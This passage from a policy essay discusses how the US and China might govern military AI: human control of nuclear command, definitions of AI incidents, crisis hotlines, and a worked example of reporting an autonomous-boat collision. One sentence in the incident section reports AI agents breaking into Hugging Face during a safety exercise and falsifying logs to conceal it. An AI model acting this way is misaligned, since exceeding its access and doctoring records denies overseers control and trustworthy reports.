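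### The UN resolution

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes well beyond the Lima wording by demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice, and mentions hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times among the dangers.

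The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China abstained.

Three governments with broad human-control policies of their own voted no. None of them is likely to welcome a text that "demands" their compliance and presents human control as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are gone. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that they want machines to make nuclear decisions. China's abstention is equally weak evidence of support, since it avoided both endorsing the demand and opposing a text that quotes the Lima sentence.

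The request to publish a doctrine is the most useful part for a US–China agreement, because outsiders can check whether a government has complied. Officers and their critics can then cite the doctrine, although publishing it does not prove that officers follow it.

Countries without nuclear weapons are likely to keep pressing nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such control and mentioned early-warning systems, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

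### Starting from functions and existing tests

Saalman suggests a less political starting point. Her survey compares what AI does in particular systems, such as guidance, maintenance or sensor data analysis, because technical and industry reports contain more information about this than official doctrine does. If talks focused on these functions, negotiators could discuss equipment with both nuclear and conventional roles without first agreeing on whether to call it nuclear.

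The survey is more useful as a list of questions than as an inventory, because many entries describe where AI could be useful, not where its use has been confirmed. For example, China's H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". Discussing a function doesn't limit the use of AI in it, so these talks would be a confidence-building measure unless the governments added a rule.

The Perry World House project, launched in November 2026, aims to find measures that both Beijing and different American administrations might accept. It argues that how fast AI develops matters less than how fast armed forces adopt it, and that adoption is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This is plausible for nuclear command, where mistakes are so dangerous that officials have reason to move slowly. It is less convincing for conventional systems that share data with nuclear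 ones, given how quickly the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven.

According to the project, companies' testing standards are already partly public, so governments can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. An agreement could, for instance, require both sides to use a published method for measuring false alarms in warning software, though the results would have to stay secret.

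| Proposal | Can outsiders observe compliance? | What would it cost? | Does it cover systems with two roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend Lima to "informing and executing" | Only the published policy | Little for Washington, more secrecy for Beijing | Shared warning systems, but not conventional strikes on nuclear forces |
| Only humans may start AI-enabled attacks on NC3 (Sisson, Jiang) | Some intrusions, but not who approved them | Some freedom to automate cyber operations | Only if shared networks count as nuclear |
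| Publish a doctrine on human control (UN resolution) | Yes, though not whether officers follow it | More secrecy for Beijing than for Washington | Depends on how each state defines its nuclear systems |
| Discuss particular AI functions (Saalman) | Partly, through technical and industry reports | Little | Yes |
| Refer to public testing methods (based on Perry World House) | The method, but not the results | Little, if the results stay secret | Yes, if both kinds of software use the same tests |

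The most promising addition to the Lima statement would be a rule that a trained officer must compare any report of a nuclear attack with data from a second, independent kind of sensor before it reaches a leader as confirmed. Leaders could still receive a report immediately, before this check, but it would have to be labeled as unconfirmed and show which parts came from AI. The United States has satellites and radars that could provide such a check, and China is thought to be developing both.

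This rule would have applied to Petrov's alarm, and it would cover shared sensors because it depends on a report's content, not on which system produced it. Neither side would have to give up a weapon or a target. Outsiders could not observe the rule in a real crisis, but each government could publish the procedure and demonstrate it to the other with invented data. The main objection is the delay, since radars usually detect a missile later than satellites do. A leader who could not wait those few minutes would still have the report and would know it was unconfirmed.

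## Reporting incidents and communicating in a crisis

A second sensor can confirm that a missile is real, but not whether anyone meant to fire it. Only the government responsible can explain that, and it has to do so before the other government responds. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They described it in one sentence, which does not specify what counts as an incident, who calls, how soon, what the caller must disclose or what happens afterwards. Bessent did not explain how the notification system he had proposed would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

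The two armed forces are working on a separate arrangement. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI channel among the results of the September summit and says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". On 2 and 3 November, officials from both militaries met in Washington and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). That account mentions neither a finished memorandum nor AI. The published texts do not specify which arrangement a naval officer should use if an autonomous boat hits a foreign ship.

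### What counts as an incident

Experts have suggested several definitions of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do great physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a third possibility, an action by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

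These definitions give different answers for the same events.

| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Could look like an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a Chinese shopping site and copies a price list | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| A runaway agent shuts down a hospital's network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An autonomous boat scrapes a frigate and hurts nobody | No | No | Yes |
| Software labels a Chinese tanker as a missile boat, and an officer rejects the label | No | No | No, because China sees nothing |

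The best test for a military incident is whether the other government could mistake it for an attack. It is also the only one of the three tests that deals well with decision-support systems, since an officer can act on bad advice without any AI agent escaping. A workable rule would require a government to call when software contributed to something its forces did and the other government, seeing only the result, could take it for an attack or preparations for one.

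The weakness is that the caller has to guess how its own actions look from abroad. A short list of events that always require a call would help: a collision, the release of a weapon, a border crossing, or an intrusion into a military network. The mislabelled tanker should not trigger a call, because thousands of such reports would make the important ones easy to miss. It would instead count toward the total number of refused recommendations, which each army could share.

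### The proposal for a standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out a fuller plan. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) would have four functions:

1. *Shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.* The two sides would settle in advance whether the scraped frigate counts.
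2. *Routine exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules.* Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.
3. *Notification procedures.* These would cover who sends a message, to whom and in what form.
4. *Consultation and review after an incident.* Specialists would work out what went wrong once the immediate danger had passed.

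A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the parts in phases. Military AI problems in the physical world would go to existing defence channels, adapted for the purpose. For example, people who already deal with ships would handle a collision involving an autonomous boat.

Godek and Elmgren argue that US–China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Their own agenda would be hard to keep narrow, because it includes an exchange on domestic governance that could cover almost any AI policy. MacCarthy and Schonander raise a similar objection to Triolo's plan for the governments to define red lines on everything from cyber operations to the theft of AI models. They think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase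 of talks.

Notification procedures should come first because they need the least agreement. Two navies can use the same notification form without agreeing on how to classify risks.

Each government also has to find out about its own incidents. Triolo told VOA that both would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, as well as technical staff to handle the reports. Neither country has an obvious office for this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, several American bodies are competing to lead model evaluation, while China divides the work among at least eight ministries, agencies and networks. Armies have a simpler reporting chain, but a commander whose software has just caused a collision has reason to delay the report.

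### Channels that worked and calls that nobody answered

The familiar model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet ambassador depended on a telegraph messenger and could only pray that he would not stop on the way. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It carried text rather than speech so that translators could work from exact words.

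The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement is a closer precedent for military software, because it dealt with crews instead of presidents. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The agreement forbade mock attacks with guns or missile launchers, introduced common signals and required several days' notice of dangerous exercises. The navies passed reports of incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. But the agreement could not restrain a government that wanted a collision. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

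The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It committed them to talk about safety at sea but set no rules for encounters between their ships or aircraft. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. American diplomats called Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

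In 2014 the two defence ministries added rules for encounters between ships, and in 2015 for encounters between aircraft. The rules are voluntary and their record is mixed. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the decade before. Part of the reason the 1972 US–Soviet agreement worked better is probably that both navies sailed near each other's coasts and wanted protection, whereas most US–China encounters happen near China. Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves and has less interest in making them safer.

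Political disputes have also interrupted these contacts. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The two governments agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

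The maritime consultations are working again. The two militaries met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules and chose topics for 2027, according to the PLA Navy in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had also met in Hawaii in May. The South China Morning Post reported that the delegations at an earlier round in Qingdao included officers from the US Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces and from the Chinese navy and air force. Such officers can tell when an account of a manoeuvre is implausible.

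The 1972 agreement had several advantages that an AI channel could copy. It covered behaviour that both crews could see, specialists ran it with little publicity, and the yearly meeting gave them a reason to keep records. It also did not limit the size of either fleet. The focus on visible behaviour will be harder to copy, because a crew that sees another vessel turn cannot see the AI recommendation behind the turn.

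### Who calls, and how fast

Jiang proposes a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times. A government could use it to say that its AI had acted by mistake or without permission, or that investigators did not yet know what had happened. The last option is valuable because officers will rarely know the cause in the first hour.

A new phone line would not solve the problem Freeman describes, though, because in 2001 and 2023 the equipment worked but nobody wanted to answer. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends housing the channel in civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military channels. The events of 2022 support that reasoning. But the civilian AI dialogue depends on trade talks, which political disputes can also disrupt, and a finance official would still have to call the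 navy to find out what had happened.

It is better to report incidents involving ships, aircraft and weapons through the existing defence line, and those involving companies' runaway agents through a civilian office. Both should use the same form and copy each other in, so that if a political dispute shuts one line, the message can still go through the other. Logogram would also exclude clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other state. However, the receiver may not know in the first hour whether an incident is hostile, so the notice should be sent first and the event classified later.

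Duty officers should be able to acknowledge a message without waiting for a decision. A Chinese officer who replies "received at 02:46" admits and promises nothing, so Beijing could authorise that reply in advance and leave the substantive answer to the leadership. Washington would then have known whether its message had arrived, even if nobody in Beijing had agreed to discuss the balloon.

A reasonable deadline for the first message is 30 minutes after a headquarters learns of the incident. Waiting an hour or two might produce a better explanation, but the other side would spend that time coming up with its own. The second message could follow two hours later, and a fuller report after three days.

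*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The old Washington–Moscow hotline supports this argument. Its operators sent test messages every hour, so they discovered faults in calm periods and the arrival of a message was never alarming in itself. Duty officers in the Pentagon and the PLA could exchange a test notice every week and a report of a fictional incident every three months. An unanswered test would also reveal, before either side needed the channel, that someone had closed it.

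### A collision at night

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed American patrol vessel is sailing north at 12 knots in the South China Sea. A Chinese navy supply ship is 1.5 nautical miles east and 1.5 nautical miles north of it, heading due west at the same speed. The two will meet in seven and a half minutes. Under the international collision regulations, the American vessel should give way because the other ship is on its right.

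A decision-support system on a destroyer over the horizon confuses the supply ship's radar track with a fishing boat's and calculates the supply ship's course as 15 degrees too far north. On that course, the ship would cross ahead of the vessel and clear it by about 500 metres, so the system advises no change. The officer on watch, who is supervising six of these vessels, accepts the advice. The vessel hits the supply ship and injures two sailors.

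The first American message might read as follows.

| Field | Message sent at 18:44 UTC | What Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | At 18:14 UTC an uncrewed US Navy vessel struck your supply ship at the attached position. | All of it, from the ship's radar and damage |
| 2. System | The vessel is 40 metres long and carries no weapons or explosives. | The length at once; the rest only by searching the vessel |
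| 3. Intent | We did not intend the collision. | Nothing directly |
| 4. Software and people | Software predicted that your ship would pass ahead. An officer accepted its advice to hold course. We do not know why the prediction was wrong. The hash of the sealed log is attached. | Nothing yet; later, the log against the ship's own radar record |
| 5. Current state | We have stopped the vessel and are withdrawing the five others that use this software. Our crewed ships will stay 10 nautical miles away unless you request medical help. | All the movements, by radar and satellite |
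| 6. Next step | We will write again by 20:44 UTC. Please confirm receipt. | Whether the second message arrives on time |

Field 3 matters most to the injured side, but it is the hardest field for Beijing to check, so its credibility depends on the other fields. Field 5 is better evidence of good faith than an apology because withdrawing five vessels requires some sacrifice from the US Navy, and Chinese radar can track them.

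The hash in field 4 commits the Americans to one version of events before they know what the Chinese recorded. They could still have altered the log in the half-hour before sealing it, but a forged log would have to match radar data from a Chinese ship without the forgers having seen that data. Admitting that an officer approved the course also makes the report more credible, because the players in the Thailand exercise concluded that nobody would believe a bare claim that an algorithm had made a mistake.

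The message omits the radar's range, the software's supplier and the vessel's mission. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information, and the first notice doesn't need to include any. For the later review, the Americans could release only the log from the seven and a half minutes before the collision, with positions plotted on a chart instead of raw sensor data.

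China might well keep the damaged vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later, after diplomatic protests. The two governments should agree in advance on a deadline for returning such vessels and on whether the finder may open them. They should also state that the 2014 rules apply to vessels without crews, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew, and lawyers could otherwise dispute the point during a crisis.

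Officers in the maritime consultations could review the case within 30 days. The Americans would explain how the software merged the two tracks, what they had changed and whether the new version had passed the old tests. A deadline is necessary because governments are slow to publish their mistakes. More than seven months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon still had not released its report. The review should leave blame and compensation to diplomats, because officers will say as little as possible if they expect their country to have to pay.

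### A false report or a delaying tactic

A government could ram a ship on purpose and then report a software fault. The excuse is attractive because it is easy to make, and a channel for reporting AI incidents would give governments an official way to offer it.

Some rough numbers show how much a notice should change the receiver's mind. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the collision was deliberate. It expects Washington to send a notice after 90 percent of accidents and after 60 percent of deliberate collisions. The probability that the collision was deliberate, given a notice, is then

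(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14 percent.

So the notice alone should hardly reassure anyone. Beijing might then find that the log matches its own radar and that the five vessels really left. If that would happen after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate collisions, the probability that the collision was deliberate falls to about 2 percent. Most of the reassurance comes from claims Beijing can check, so a notice without such claims deserves little weight.

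A navy could believably blame software for one collision, but four in a year with ships near the same disputed reef would look like a policy. Even if all four were accidents, a navy that kept using the software after the second would be responsible for the third and fourth.

A government might also use the channel to stall, promising a full explanation by evening and moving its forces in the afternoon. The agreement should therefore make clear that a notice does not oblige the receiver to wait, lower its alert level or give up self-defence. The fixed time for the second message limits the delay, and the receiver can watch the sender's ships in the meantime. A government that lied would still gain an hour or two, but between nuclear-armed navies it would be more dangerous to have no channel for quickly explaining a real accident.

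### When software moves faster than a call

Jiang also warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has understood the first event. If each program responds within two seconds, the two could exchange 900 responses before the 30-minute notice arrives.

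No hotline can fix this, and a faster one would not help much. The two governments could have their computers exchange automatic warnings, but a hacker might forge one, and a faulty system could report that nothing was wrong. Automatic messages should be limited to simple facts. Ships already send one such message. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and can broadcast the same status by radio. The American patrol vessel could send this signal automatically whenever it loses contact with its operators. It would not have done so on the night of the collision, because neither the software nor the officer had detected a problem.

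Safeguards against fast exchanges have to be in place before the exchanges start. Defensive software could block traffic, isolate computers and disconnect the military's own networks at full speed, but would need a named person's approval for any action that reaches into a foreign network. Commanders will object that the delay lets attackers escape, and sometimes it will, but it would not slow defence inside their own networks. Each military would have to enforce this rule on itself, as with the rule on attacks on nuclear command systems.

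A call is still useful after the first exchange because leaders act more slowly than software. Two programs may disable a hundred servers in a minute, but a president usually takes longer to decide to answer with missiles or a blockade, so a message that arrives in 30 minutes may reach the people involved before they decide. The maritime consultations would be a good place to test whether 30 minutes is realistic. Each navy could send the six fields about an invented collision, without telling the other's duty officers in advance which day it would do so, and time the acknowledgement.
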